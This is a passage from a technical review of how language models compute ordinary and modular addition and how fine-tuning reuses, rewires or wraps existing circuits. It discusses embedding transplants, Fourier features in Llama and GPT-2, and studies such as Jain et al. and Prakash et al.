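Zhou and colleagues then tested which part of the pretrained model helps it learn addition. They froze GPT-2-small's pretrained token embeddings and randomly initialized all its other weights. After training on the sums, this network reached 100% accuracy, compared with 53.95% when the embeddings also started at random. It learned much faster too, and the result held for all five random seeds.

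The 12 layers of the transplanted network contained no addition circuit at the start, so the embeddings must have been enough for it to learn addition. The experiment doesn't show what happened in the later layers of the fine-tuned GPT-2-XL, because those layers were pretrained too. Fine-tuning may have used circuits that were already there, or it may have built new ones on top of the embeddings, as the transplanted network had to. It may also have added only a wrapper, a small, localised change on top of a capability that it left largely intact. To distinguish these cases, researchers have to compare the same model before and after fine-tuning.

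Two larger pretrained models give some indirect evidence that the later layers matter. Zhou and colleagues tested GPT-J (6 billion parameters) and Phi-2 (2.7 billion) without fine-tuning. Both needed solved examples in the prompt to add at all. With four examples, the outputs of their last 15 layers had spikes at periods similar to those in GPT-2-XL, and 93% of GPT-J's errors and 73% of Phi-2's were multiples of 10. This suggests that ordinary pretraining can produce similar mechanisms, at least in models larger than GPT-2-XL.

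When three closed models, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and PaLM-2, made errors, 87% to 100% of those errors were multiples of 10. This is much weaker evidence for the same mechanism, because forgetting a carry in ordinary column addition also produces an error of 10 or 100.

GPT-2 uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, so unless the researchers separated the two, the transplant also supplied a frozen unembedding matrix. In that case, the network already had suitable number vectors at both input and output and had to learn only the computation between them.

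Tied embeddings also affect how to read the spectra. Zhou and colleagues found spikes in the scores from most layers of the transplanted network and took them as a sign that the layers had learned to use the Fourier features. But a component with output h gives the number n the score e(n) · h, and the Fourier component of these scores at frequency ν is F(ν) · h. If the entries of h are independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance σ², the expected power is

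σ² ‖F(ν)‖²

which is the spectrum of the embeddings themselves, multiplied by a constant. Even a component that outputs noise would therefore show spikes at periods 2, 5 and 10. In the from-scratch network, whose embeddings have no such spikes, it would show none.

This problem affects the spectra of the transplanted network but not the filter experiments on GPT-2-XL, because those measure changes in the answers. The same caution applies to a GPT-2-XL fine-tuned on multiplication, which showed spikes at familiar periods and was about 75% accurate.

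### What in the embeddings helps

The pretrained embeddings of GPT-2-small contain usable remainders as well as spikes. A linear probe in *Convergent Evolution* recovered the last digit from them with a κ of 99.9%. But the embeddings also contain the approximate size of each number, and their scale differs from that of random embeddings. Any of these properties could have helped the transplanted network.

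Three more runs would separate the explanations. The first would give each number the frozen embedding of another number, which keeps the scale and the set of vectors but destroys the arithmetic structure. The second would filter the short-period waves out of the embeddings but keep the information about size. The third would freeze random embeddings to test whether freezing itself matters. If the short-period waves cause the improvement, all three runs should do clearly worse than the original transplant.

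There is some evidence that periodic structure can help by itself. *FoNE* (Zhou, Fu and colleagues) constructs number embeddings directly from Fourier features instead of learning them from text, and *Convergent Evolution* cites it as showing that such embeddings improve arithmetic learning. This result makes it plausible that the periodic structure in GPT-2's embeddings was useful, but does not show how much of the gain in the transplant came from that structure.

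Jia (2026), in *Beyond Embedding Transfer*, measured the contribution of each part of a network in a purely algorithmic setting. One-layer transformers first learned a + b modulo 113. Jia then copied some of their parts into new networks, choosing from the embeddings, the unembedding matrix and the block (the attention heads and the MLP). Jia rescaled each copied part to the size of the random weights it replaced. The new networks then had to learn 2a + b modulo 113 from 20% of the pairs.

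A run counted as successful once its validation accuracy was at least 90% in 21 consecutive checks, 50 steps apart, so success took at least about 1,000 steps. Each failed run counts as 30,000 steps in the averages.

| Copied parts | Successful runs | Average steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 of 12 | 27,950 |
| Block | 0 of 12 | 30,000 |
| Embeddings | 12 of 12 | 4,221 |
| Unembedding | 12 of 12 | 2,596 |
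| Embeddings and unembedding | 12 of 12 | 1,675 |
| Embeddings and block | 12 of 12 | 1,354 |
| Unembedding and block | 12 of 12 | 1,158 |
| All three | 12 of 12 | 1,058 |

The block was useless alone but saved hundreds or thousands of steps when combined with another part. This makes sense because a block reads and writes particular directions in the residual stream. If the embeddings place the numbers along other directions, the block can't use them. A pretrained language model's later layers could likewise be useful but show no benefit when transplanted alone.

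Copying the unembedding matrix alone helped more than copying the embeddings alone, so the tied matrix in GPT-2 may have contributed as much through the output as through the input. But the ranking could depend on depth. In two-layer networks, leaving out only the embeddings when copying lowered average test accuracy over the first 5,000 steps by 90 points.

The scale of the embeddings also mattered. When Jia copied them without rescaling, the average rose from 4,221 steps to 18,033. A fair comparison between pretrained and random embeddings therefore has to match their scale, and no such matching is reported for the GPT-2 experiments. The donor networks in this study were small and had learned a closely related modular task, so the results can't be used to predict how much the blocks of a language model would contribute.

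### Pretraining with and without meaningful numbers

Comparing a pretrained model with one that starts from random weights tests the combined effect of everything pretraining provides, including grammar, the scale of the weights and the ability to move information between positions. *Convergent Evolution* makes a narrower comparison between two models it fine-tuned on long addition. Both had learned the same language, but one had seen numbers in their original contexts and the other had seen only randomly drawn numbers.

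The model trained on the original text learned faster, though the paper shows this only in learning curves and doesn't quantify the speed-up. The two models had the same architecture and nearly identical spikes in their embeddings, so the faster learning must have come from the meaningful numbers in the training text.

The cause could lie anywhere in the network. Pretraining on the original text produced embeddings with separable remainders, but it also rewarded processing numbers in the later layers. In the altered text, a number is almost no help in predicting the words around it, so the second model may have learned to ignore numbers. Fine-tuning would first have to undo that, which would put the second model at a further disadvantage in the comparison.

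Swapping the two models' number embeddings before fine-tuning could locate the effect. If the altered model became as fast as the original one, the embeddings would be responsible. If it did not, the result would be harder to interpret, because the later layers of one model may not fit the embeddings of the other.

The result also concerns only the speed of learning. For long addition, text seems to give the model a head start on features that the task would produce anyway. But in fine-tuning on short, single-token sums, the decimal features can come only from the text.

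### Embeddings that suit the modulus

For modular addition, the most relevant evidence comes from Xu, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Let Me Grok for You*. They trained a three-layer feed-forward network on addition modulo 113, using 25% of the pairs, and varied only how they represented the numbers at the start:

- With *one-hot* vectors, which give every number its own coordinate and say nothing about order, the network grokked after a long delay.
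- With *binary* digits, it generalised gradually during training.
- With *Fourier* vectors, made of sines and cosines at seven frequencies that fit the modulus, it fitted the training pairs and generalised perfectly at the same time.
- With vectors from *text-embedding-3-small*, an OpenAI model that turns a piece of text into a list of numbers, the long delay returned.

The Fourier vectors provide step 1 of the clock algorithm, so most of the usual delay seems to be time spent finding suitable embeddings. The vectors from the text model contain general information about numbers but did not remove the delay. This fits the expectation that decimal structure is of little use for a prime modulus such as 113. However, this result comes from only one set of vectors, shortened to 128 dimensions, and a model that embeds whole texts may represent numbers differently from GPT-2's token embeddings.

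Xu and colleagues also developed a method, GrokTransfer, for obtaining suitable embeddings when nobody knows the right frequencies. It has two steps.

1. Train a very small network on the same task until it generalises at least partly. For modular addition, its embedding matrix A has just four entries per number.
2. Start the larger network with the embeddings A · B, where B is a random matrix that stretches the four entries to the larger network's width. Then train all weights, including A and B.

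An eight-layer transformer that started with embeddings from a small network learned addition modulo 113 with almost no delay between fitting the training pairs and generalising. The small network had reached only 30% test accuracy. Training both networks took 74 seconds, compared with 393 seconds for the transformer alone. Embeddings taken before the small network had begun to generalise did not have this effect.

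Xu and colleagues used no text or extra data, so GrokTransfer is not evidence about language. It does show that the results with GPT-2-small are not unique to pretrained language models. In both cases, embeddings that contained the right structure let randomly initialised layers learn a task that they otherwise learned late or badly. The right structure depends on the task, and training on text provides it for ordinary decimal addition.

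Researchers could test this by repeating the GPT-2-small transplant with addition modulo 100 and modulo 101. If the frozen pretrained embeddings help much more with 100, their decimal periods are probably the reason. Fine-tuning the complete pretrained model on the same sums would show what the later layers add. If the model can reuse a circuit for ordinary addition, those layers should help at both moduli, since it would need the ordinary sum in either case.

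## How a pretrained model computes a modular sum

Questions about months, weekdays and hours require modular addition, and some pretrained models answer many of them correctly without fine-tuning. Their method is the best available evidence of what a model might reuse during fine-tuning on modular sums.

One way to find the month six months after August is the clock algorithm, which adds angles on a circle with 12 positions. Another way, *sum-then-reduce*, treats August as 8, computes the ordinary sum 6 + 8 = 14, and then converts 14 to February.

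The clock algorithm and sum-then-reduce always give the same answers but have different intermediate results. For example, six months after August and one month after January are both February. The clock algorithm reaches the same angle for both questions, so they are indistinguishable after the addition. In sum-then-reduce, the model has 14 for the August question and 2 for the January question. Researchers can test for this difference by copying the activity that follows the addition into a run on a plain sum such as "3 + 5 =". If the model then answers 14 with the August activity and 2 with the January activity, the copied activity must have contained the ordinary sum.

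### Circles that identify the month

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) made the case for the clock algorithm. They found that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B arrange weekdays and months in order on circles. They then tested whether Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use the circles to answer questions such as "Four months from January is". At the token for the month, they moved the model's activity to another month's point on the circle and replaced the rest of that layer's activity with its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as copying in all of the layer's activity from a prompt about the other month.

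Later layers therefore read the month named in the question from the circle. But a model using sum-then-reduce would also need the month, and could read it from a circle before converting it to a number. Engels and colleagues intervened before the model had combined the month with the offset, so their experiment can't show how it adds the two. A model can also have the circles without being able to add on them. GPT-2 has them, but it answered only 10 of the 144 month questions correctly, fewer than the 12 it would have got right by always naming the same month.

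### Accuracy on months, weekdays and hours

Feucht and colleagues studied the addition itself in Llama-3.1-8B. They asked the model 288 questions about months, 98 about weekdays and 1,152 about hours, covering every month, weekday and hour with offsets of up to two full cycles. For comparison, they also gave it 10,000 plain additions of numbers from 1 to 100, and it got 97.2% right. In the table, an answer wraps if the count passes the end of the cycle, as in two months after December.

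| Task | All questions | Offsets in first cycle | Offsets in second cycle | No wrapping | Wrapping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Months | 65.3% | 81.9% | 48.6% | 100% | 55.0% |
| Weekdays | 71.4% | 91.8% | 51.0% | 95.2% | 64.9% |
| Hours | 70.8% | 97.0% | 44.6% | 100% | 60.6% |

The clock algorithm doesn't predict this gap, because on a circle, four months after November is no harder to compute than four months after January. Larger offsets explain some of the gap, since they wrap more often. But it remains when the offset is at most 12 months. Based on the percentages, the model got all 66 of those questions right when the answer didn't wrap and 52 of 78 when it did. The wrapping questions still have larger offsets on average, so accuracy alone can't show whether wrapping itself makes a question harder.

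### The addition at layer 18

To find where the model adds, Feucht and colleagues used distributed alignment search on questions it had answered correctly. They looked in the residual stream at the last token for small subspaces that carry the month, the offset or the answer. In the 32-layer model, the offset reaches the last token at about layer 15 and the month at about layer 18.

Just before the MLP in layer 18, swapping the month's subspace between two prompts produced the predicted answer in 93% of tests, and swapping the offset's did so in 98%. Just after this MLP, the success rate for swapping the month was about 80 percentage points lower, while swapping the answer's subspace worked in 85% of tests. This MLP therefore seems to combine the two inputs. Weekdays and hours gave the same pattern. In plain addition, the two inputs were harder to separate before the MLP (swaps worked in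 62% and 64% of tests), but swapping the answer afterwards worked in 97%.

The month circle is absent at this point. Probes detected it at the month's own token in every part of the network, but at the last token they could not reliably detect a circle for the answer until layers 22 to 25. The model thus has a circle for the input month and, later, one for the answer, but it does not use either to do the addition.

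### Swapping sums between tasks

Feucht and colleagues then copied activity between tasks in both directions, replacing only the subspaces that carry the two tasks' answers. For months and plain addition, these subspaces together cover at most 24 of the residual stream's 4,096 dimensions.

Copying activations from "6 + 8 =" into a question about months should produce February if the later layers take an ordinary sum as input. The copying produced the predicted month about as often as the model answers such questions correctly without it. For weekdays and hours, the success rate was at least 40%.

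Patching in the opposite direction separates the two algorithms. When activity from a question about months was copied into a plain addition, the model gave the month question's ordinary sum in over 60% of cases. Sums of 3 and 15 led to different numbers, even though both correspond to March. The patch never made the model name a month. The 60% includes answers that were exactly 100 too high, such as 114 for 14. Sums of months never reach 100, so the copied activity may contain no information about the hundreds digit.

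The test also showed why the model gets some questions wrong, such as which month is twenty months after October. When Feucht and colleagues copied activity from these missed questions into plain addition problems, the model gave the correct ordinary sum (30 in the October example) 63% of the time. In those cases, the model had added correctly and failed only when converting the sum to a month.

Weekdays fit the pattern less neatly than months. The patches worked best on the assumption that Monday is 5, perhaps because text has a standard numbering for months but not for weekdays. In the steering experiment described next, the best assumption was that Saturday is 0. The two assumptions partly agree if the model mostly uses the last digit, since Saturday is 10 when Monday is 5. But Feucht and colleagues do not claim to understand how the model numbers the days.

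### Steering with probes from plain addition

The model could still represent the ordinary sum in many ways. Feucht and colleagues trained probes on plain additions to read the sine and cosine of 2πn/T from the model's activations, where n is the sum and T the period. The probes worked well for periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, none of which matches the number of days in a week, months in a year or hours in a day.

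To test whether the model uses these waves in the cyclic tasks, they changed them during questions about months, weekdays and hours. If the probes read the values s and c for a given period, the current radius is r = √(s² + c²). To change the sum to n′, they set

c → α r cos(2πn′/T) and s → α r sin(2πn′/T)

where α is the strength of the intervention. In "four months after March", for example, changing the sum from 7 to 6 should turn July into June.

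On average over all questions, the probability shifted to the expected answer for each target. This is stronger evidence than a good probe fit, because the probes were not trained on any cyclic tasks. But the shift required an α of 10, which makes the waves ten times their natural size, and the results varied between questions. Steering worked for most targets on "seven months after January" and mostly failed on "three months after January". Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, a summary from the company where several of the researchers work, acknowledges that the explanation is incomplete for this reason.

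### The 28 shared neurons

A few neurons perform most of the computation. Feucht and colleagues selected the neurons in layer 18 whose output falls largely within the subspace for the answer. They found 28 for plain addition, about 0.2% of the neurons in that MLP. By the same criterion, they found 16 for months, 15 for weekdays and 26 for hours, and all but one of these were among the 28.

The next table shows the effect of setting either these 28 neurons or all the others in the layer's MLP to zero. The cyclic tasks use offsets of up to one cycle, and the intact model's accuracy differs slightly from that in the earlier table.

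| Task | Intact | Without the 28 | With only the 28 | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 91.8% | 40.8% | 89.8% | 14.3% |
| Months | 81.3% | 36.8% | 77.8% | 8.3% |
| Hours | 93.1% | 50.7% | 80.6% | 4.2% |
| Plain addition | 94.6% | 24.1% | 86.4% | 0.5% |

Removing the 28 neurons reduces accuracy far more than removing all the others in the layer, so their effect isn't just a result of disturbing the layer. Accuracy without them is still well above chance, so other layers, or other neurons in this one, must also contribute to the sum.

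The neurons fall into groups that respond with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100, and each group writes to the circle with the same period. Goodfire explains that for 6 + 8, the groups separately compute that the sum is 0 modulo 2, 4 modulo 5 and 4 modulo 10. As in the fine-tuned GPT-2-XL, the sum's approximate size must come from elsewhere, such as the longer waves. The two neurons with period 2 sharpen the result, and without them, probability moves to neighbouring months with the wrong parity.

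Sum-then-reduce in this model therefore contains something close to the clock algorithm, but with decimal periods instead of 12. Llama's MLP neurons suit this algorithm because each one multiplies two readings of the residual stream. In 17 of the 28 neurons, one reading responds mainly to the starting point and the other to the offset (measured on hours). The trigonometric formulas for adding angles require multiplying a wave in one input by a wave in the other, although Feucht and colleagues do not show that the neurons implement those formulas exactly.

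### The unexplained reduction

How the model gets from 14 to February is unknown. It might subtract 12, or it might have learned separately that 13 goes with January, 14 with February and so on. Its accuracy on months is 100% for sums up to 12, 68% for sums from 13 to 24, and 31% for sums from 25 to 36. Either method could explain this drop. The model could have learned the pairs for larger numbers less well if those numbers rarely stand for months in text, or subtraction could become less reliable when the model has to repeat it.

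The model doesn't seem to have a general way to take remainders. Feucht and colleagues asked it "What is (a + b) mod k?" for numbers up to 200 and moduli from 2 to 100, and it did badly for most moduli, including 7, 12 and 24. Even when they limited the sums to the range of the cyclic tasks, it did worse on them than on the equivalent questions about days, months and hours. Engels and colleagues had also found that Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B could not do sums such as 5 + 3 modulo 7.

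These prompts contained no solved examples, so the model may partly have failed to recognise the task. Copying activations from "What is (8 + 6) mod 12?" into a run on a plain addition prompt would show how much of the calculation the model completes. If the output were 14, the model would be missing only the reduction modulo 12, which fine-tuning could supply.

The evidence for sum-then-reduce comes from one model, on questions that involve counting forwards. Counting backwards from a given month, or finding the number of months between two dates, might involve other mechanisms.

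### Rival accounts of ordinary addition

Researchers also disagree about how pretrained models compute an ordinary sum. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark describe numbers in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B as points on a helix, which combines a straight line with circles:

helix(a) = C · [a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10, 100]

Here C is a fitted matrix that maps these nine values into the residual stream. In GPT-J, attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, move the helices for a and b to the last token. MLPs 14 to 18 build the helix for a + b, and MLPs 19 to 27 turn it into an answer. Replacing the actual activations for a with the fitted helix preserved most of their effect on the answer. Kantamneni and Tegmark conclude that the models use the clock algorithm, but they could not isolate the step that combines the angles. The helix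 for a + b also had less causal effect in Llama-3.1-8B than in the other two models. The only modular task they tested was computing a modulo 2, for which one of the decimal circles already gives the answer.

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2025), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, found a "bag of heuristics" rather than such a system. This is a sparse set of neurons that each apply a simple rule, such as responding when one of the inputs falls within a certain range. No single rule gives the answer, but together the rules favour the correct one. Disabling a few of the heuristics relevant to a sum greatly reduced accuracy at every training stage examined, so Nikankin and colleagues think it unlikely that a separate algorithm exists alongside the heuristics.

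In *Modular Arithmetic*, Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025) argue that language models add using separate circuits for the units, tens and hundreds digits. "Modular" here refers to modules, not remainders. In their example, the model computes 347 + 231 = 578. Replacing the activity of its units neurons with their activity from 261 + 512 = 773 changes the answer to 573. In Llama 3 8B, such swaps changed only the intended digit in 51% of additions for the units, 33% for the tens and 69% for the hundreds. The rates were about half as high in the 70-billion-parameter version. The main tests excluded sums with carries, where the digits are not independent. About 60% of the neurons in an average layer of Llama 3 8B belonged to at least one of the circuits.

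These accounts overlap. For example, a neuron that responds whenever the sum ends in 4 is a heuristic, belongs to a units circuit and has a period of 10. The accounts differ on whether such neurons form an organised system. In layer 18 of Llama-3.1-8B the neurons seem to form one, because the outputs of those with the same period add up to a point at roughly the correct angle on the circle for that period.

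A model may also use different mechanisms for different sums. In *Algorithmic Phase Transitions in Language Models*, Sun, Sun and Shepard (2024) found that different attention heads matter in Gemma-2-2b depending on how many digits the two numbers have. They interpret this as a change of algorithm, although the same algorithm could run on different heads. In either case, a fine-tuned model might reuse existing mechanisms only for short sums.

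### Fine-tuning on explicit modular sums

There appears to be no rigorous study of fine-tuning a pretrained language model on explicit modular addition. The closest is *LLM Internals for Math Reasoning*, one researcher's informal report on small experiments. It describes fine-tuning Pythia-70M for 60 epochs on arithmetic with a modulus of 59. An added loss term rewarded the model for representing numbers as regular waves.

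The report measures this structure with a score called Fourier concentration, which is 0.085 for random vectors and 0.976 for a small network that has grokked modular addition. Fine-tuning raised the score from 0.38 to 0.957, but accuracy peaked at 20.3% and then collapsed. The researcher concludes that the number representations took the form found in the small network, but the rest of the model wasn't set up to use them.

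That is possible, but the experiment can't establish it. The added loss rewarded the score directly, so a high score is weak evidence that the waves were useful for addition. Sixty epochs is also very few compared with the roughly 10,000 that the reference network needed to generalise. The report gives no results for fine-tuning without the added loss or for the same model trained from random weights.

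It is also unclear which task the 20.3% refers to. The starting score of 0.38 is closer to the report's figure for multiplication (0.378) than for addition (0.355). Some of the report's other tests evidently used ordinary arithmetic, since they involve products of 696 or more, which cannot be remainders modulo 59. If the 20.3% refers to multiplication, the loss encouraged the wrong waves, because small networks that grok modular multiplication order the numbers differently than for addition.

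A better experiment would test whether the model depends on the waves. *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* (2026) does this for models that learned modular addition and subtraction in several synthetic languages. It records the MLP's activity at the equals sign for every pair of inputs and picks out the waves that vary with a + b, or with a − b for subtraction. A small set of these waves was enough to preserve the model's solution, and performance depended on them. The same test in Pythia-70M could have shown whether the waves produced the 20.3%.

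### What reuse and rebuilding predict

The experiments on months suggest how to test a model such as Llama-3.1-8B after fine-tuning on addition modulo 113. If the model reuses ordinary addition, copying activity from 70 + 60 modulo 113 into a plain sum should produce 130, and copying activity from the plain sum 70 + 60 into a modular one should produce 17. Removing the 28 neurons should also harm both tasks. If the model has rebuilt the clock, the activity for 70 + 60 modulo 113 should be interchangeable with the activity for 8 + 9, because both give 17, and removing the 28 neurons should leave modular addition largely intact.

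Rebuilding also requires new waves with periods of 113/k for some whole numbers k. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) finds that in networks trained from scratch, several frequencies compete within each neuron during training. Pretrained weights might influence which ones dominate. Removing the dominant frequencies, whichever they are, should destroy the model's accuracy on modular sums, but removing the decimal waves should not.

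Researchers could run a purely behavioural test by leaving one ordinary sum out of the training data. The answer is 17 for 113 pairs, of which 18 add up to 17 and 95 add up to 130. The test would exclude the 95 pairs that add up to 130, which are less than 1% of the table. A model that converts ordinary sums with a learned list would have no entry for 130, so it should fail on the excluded pairs even if it gets the other 18 right. A model that uses the clock should succeed, because 17 and 130 are the same angle. Success would not prove that the model uses the clock, because a model that had learned to subtract 113 would also succeed. Training a network from scratch on the same split would show whether the clock generalises to the missing sum.

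The modulus should also affect how hard the reduction is. With a modulus of 10, the last digit of the ordinary sum is already the answer, so the model can read it from its circle of period 10. The two algorithms are then practically the same, and this modulus can't distinguish them. For larger moduli, the reduction preserves some decimal features and changes others, as the sum 130 shows:

| Modulus | Answer for 70 + 60 | What the reduction preserves |
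|---|---|---|
| 110 | 20 | Last digit |
| 112 | 18 | Parity |
| 115 | 15 | Remainder modulo 5 |
| 113 | 17 | None of these |

If a fine-tuned model reuses its decimal features, it should learn modulus 110 most easily and 113 least easily, with 112 and 115 in between. If it rebuilds the clock instead, how each modulus relates to those features shouldn't matter. A network trained from scratch may also learn some moduli more easily because of their factors, so, as with the comparison of 100 and 101, the evidence for reuse would be a larger advantage for 110 in the pretrained model than in the from-scratch network.

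The likelier outcome probably depends on whether the model can already add. Llama-3.1-8B computes ordinary sums of this size well, so it would only have to learn to convert the 225 possible sums, from 0 to 224, to remainders. That seems easier than building new circles and a way to add on them, so reuse is the better guess, at least early in fine-tuning. Pythia-70M had almost nothing to reuse, since it got only 0.03% of additions right before fine-tuning. Its poor result is therefore no evidence that a larger model would fail to reuse ordinary addition.

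## Whether fine-tuning reuses, rewires or wraps existing circuits

If Llama-3.1-8B learned addition modulo 113 by keeping its ordinary addition and learning one more step, which turns 130 into 17, fine-tuning would leave most of its addition circuit intact. Studies of other tasks disagree about how often fine-tuning does this. Some find that it wraps an old capability, others that it improves the existing circuit or reconnects that circuit's parts. In the table, x is the input and f is what the model computed before fine-tuning.

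| Claim | What happens inside the model | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrapping | The model still computes f(x), and a small, localised change g turns it into a new answer g(f(x)) | No small deletion restores the old answers, and relearning them takes as long as in a model that never knew them |
| Reuse | The components that did the task before do the same jobs afterwards, only better | The old circuit does no better in the fine-tuned model than random components, or its components now carry different quantities |
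| Rewiring | Mostly the same components take part, but information reaches them along different connections | The connections change no more than they do when researchers extract a circuit twice from one unchanged model |

### A wrapper around counting

The evidence for wrappers comes mainly from Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*. They compiled a transformer instead of training it, so they knew its circuit exactly. To do this, they used Tracr, a software library that translates a short program into transformer weights. Their program counted the letter a in a string, and they then fine-tuned the model to count b instead.

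In some of the fine-tuning strings, the number of b's exceeded the number of a's by a fixed amount q. A model can answer correctly on these strings by counting the a's, as before, and adding q, but this shortcut fails on all other strings. Jain and colleagues call an old capability *weakly relevant* if transforming its output gives the right answers on the fine-tuning examples but not on the new task in general, and *strongly relevant* if it gives the right answers on both.

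Ordinary addition is strongly relevant to addition modulo 113, since the remainder when the ordinary sum is divided by 113 is always the correct answer. Badly chosen training pairs could still produce a faulty wrapper. If every pair added up to 113 or more, the model could learn to subtract 113 each time, which would turn 20 + 30 into −63.

The next table shows how accurately the compiled model counted b's after fine-tuning with a learning rate of 0.01.

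| Fine-tuning strings with the fixed difference | Accuracy on strings with it | Accuracy on strings without it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96.3% | 98.8% |
| 80% | 99.6% | 97.0% |
| 90% | 98.5% | 39.3% |
| All | 98.3% | 0.2% |

The model in the last row still attends to the a's and adjusts the result; it hasn't learned to count b's. When Jain and colleagues deleted a single weight from models that had learned this shortcut, accuracy at counting a's rose by over 60%. Models fine-tuned without the fixed difference showed no such effect. Fine-tuning doesn't always produce a wrapper, though. In the 80% row, one exception in five strings was enough for the model to learn to count b's.

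### Bringing the old task back

Trained models are messier than compiled ones, so Jain and colleagues repeated the experiment with a small transformer of about three million parameters. It learned several counting and indexing tasks on 250-letter strings generated by a probabilistic grammar, a set of rules that randomly expand symbols into longer sequences. They then fine-tuned the model to count only b's. In the strings with the shortcut, the number of b's was always one more than the number of a's.

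This time, the researchers controlled relevance through the pretraining data. When b's made up 30% of the letters to be counted, the model already had the ability it needed. When they made up only 0.1%, it could do little more than count a's, which was only weakly relevant. The researchers looked for the old ability in three ways.

The first was pruning. Setting a weight w to zero changes the loss L by roughly

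ΔL ≈ −w · ∂L/∂w

so the deletions that should help an old task most are those with the largest w · ∂L/∂w on that task. Jain and colleagues applied this to whole neurons in the models that had rarely counted b's in pretraining. After fine-tuning with a small learning rate, deleting 5 to 15 neurons restored the ability to count a's and damaged the ability to count b's. The method does use the old task's loss to choose the neurons, which is a kind of training in itself. But it seems implausible that so few deletions could teach a network to count.

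Linear probes gave similar results. In most of the fine-tuned models, a probe recovered the number of a's from the residual stream about as well as in the pretrained model. Probes did clearly worse only in models that had a weakly relevant capability and were fine-tuned at the larger of the two learning rates.

The third test was *reverse fine-tuning*, which trains the fine-tuned model on the old task again and measures how quickly it relearns the task. Models with a strongly relevant capability counted a's well again after 100 to 1,000 steps, and those with a weakly relevant one took about 3,000. The control, a model that had learned to count b's but never a's, needed 4,500 steps and succeeded only with the larger learning rate. The gap between 3,000 and 4,500 steps is not large, so pruning gives more convincing evidence when the capability is only weakly relevant.

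The old ability also survived a deliberate attempt to remove it. Jain and colleagues trained a model to give the number of b's whenever the prompt asked for the number of a's, and reverse fine-tuning undid this about as quickly as it undid ordinary fine-tuning.

In another experiment, the model had learned three markers for the counting task, two of which appeared only with a. After fine-tuning on b with the third marker, the model failed to count a's after that marker but still counted them perfectly after the other two, provided b had been common enough in pretraining. A language model that seems to have lost ordinary addition after fine-tuning on modular sums may likewise have lost it only for prompts that look like the fine-tuning data. Researchers should therefore test several phrasings before concluding that the old circuit is gone.

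### How the learning rate affects what survives

Another of their compiled programs resembles sum-then-reduce more closely, because it has two steps. The model sorts the letters of a string in its first block and reads off the fifth largest in its last block. The fine-tuning task was to output the letter at a different rank, so only the second step had to change.

With a learning rate of 0.0001, fine-tuning left the sorting intact and changed the reading step, and accuracy reached 91.1% on data without a shortcut. With a rate of 0.001, fine-tuning damaged the sorting and accuracy was 28.5%. At 0.1, the original sorting pattern was also gone, but accuracy was 99.3%, so the model had apparently learned another way to do the task.

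Fine-tuning on the same task from the same starting circuit can thus either reuse that circuit or rebuild it, depending on the size of the weight updates. High accuracy isn't enough to tell which happened, and here the rebuilt solution was more accurate. In the counting model, too, further training at a very small learning rate could restore the old ability after fine-tuning at a rate of 0.01 but not 0.1. An experiment that fine-tunes a language model on modular addition should therefore test several learning rates, because the result might depend on the rate chosen.

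### A check on story writing

Jain and colleagues also tested 91-million-parameter language models trained on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. Each story comes with an instruction that lists its features, such as a plot twist. They fine-tuned the models to stop writing twists, then trained them again on stories with twists. They pretrained the control model on stories without twists.

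The fairest comparison is between the control and the models fine-tuned on stories that had no twist even though their instructions asked for one, because both started out writing twists 12% of the time. After 30 steps of training on twists, the control wrote them 31% of the time and the fine-tuned models 44% or 56%, depending on the learning rate. After 3,000 steps, the control was at 81% and the fine-tuned models were at 75% or 81%.

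Nearly all the percentages are multiples of one sixteenth, so each probably comes from about 16 stories. If so, the gap between 31% and 56% is the difference between five stories and nine. The loss on stories with twists is better evidence. In the fine-tuned models, it fell within 30 to 300 steps to a level the control never reached. This supports the view that fine-tuning hid the ability without erasing it, though writing a twist has no exact rule and nobody has located a circuit for it.

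### An entity-tracking circuit that survives arithmetic training

*Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2024) studies how fine-tuning affects a circuit for entity tracking in a larger language model. The prompt lists seven objects and their boxes, as in "The apple is in Box F", and ends with "Box F contains the". Llama-7B names the right object 66% of the time, compared with 14% for random guessing. Two fine-tuned versions of it, Goat-7B and FLoat-7B, score 82%, although their fine-tuning data contained only arithmetic. The researchers made FLoat-7B by fine-tuning all of Llama-7B's weights on Goat-7B's data.

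In Llama-7B they found a circuit of 72 attention heads in four groups:

1. Five heads collect information about the part of the list where the queried label first appeared.
2. Twenty heads at the label in the question work out the position of the matching object.
3. Seven heads bring this position to the last token.
4. Forty heads, the *value fetchers*, use the position to attend to the object and copy its name.

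Prakash and colleagues copied activity between prompts to check that the circuit tracks positions and not labels. Suppose the answer is the third object in prompt A's list and the first object in prompt B's. If the second and third groups carry positions, copying their activity from B into A should make the model name the first object in A's list. The results supported this account, and the groups had the same functions in all the fine-tuned models.

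The researchers then ran the same 72 heads in each model, replacing each remaining head's output with its average. Faithfulness here is the circuit's accuracy divided by the full model's.

| Model | Fine-tuning data | Full model | The 72 heads | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | None | 66% | 66% | 1.00 |
| Vicuna-7B | Conversations | 67% | 65% | 0.97 |
| Goat-7B | Arithmetic | 82% | 73% | 0.89 |
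| FLoat-7B | Arithmetic | 82% | 72% | 0.88 |

Random sets of 72 heads got at most 1% right. The old circuit survives fine-tuning, and in Goat it outperforms the full original model, but it doesn't account for all of the improvement. A new search in Goat found a circuit of 175 heads, including 54 of the original 72.

Prakash and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning inserts additional components into the circuit, but their results suggest a different reading. In the original Llama-7B, the 175 heads of Goat's circuit reached 77% accuracy, 11 points higher than the 72 heads of Llama's own circuit, so the larger set was already better at the task before fine-tuning. The difference in size also depends partly on the search, which started from the 90 highest-ranked heads in Llama and from 200 in Goat.

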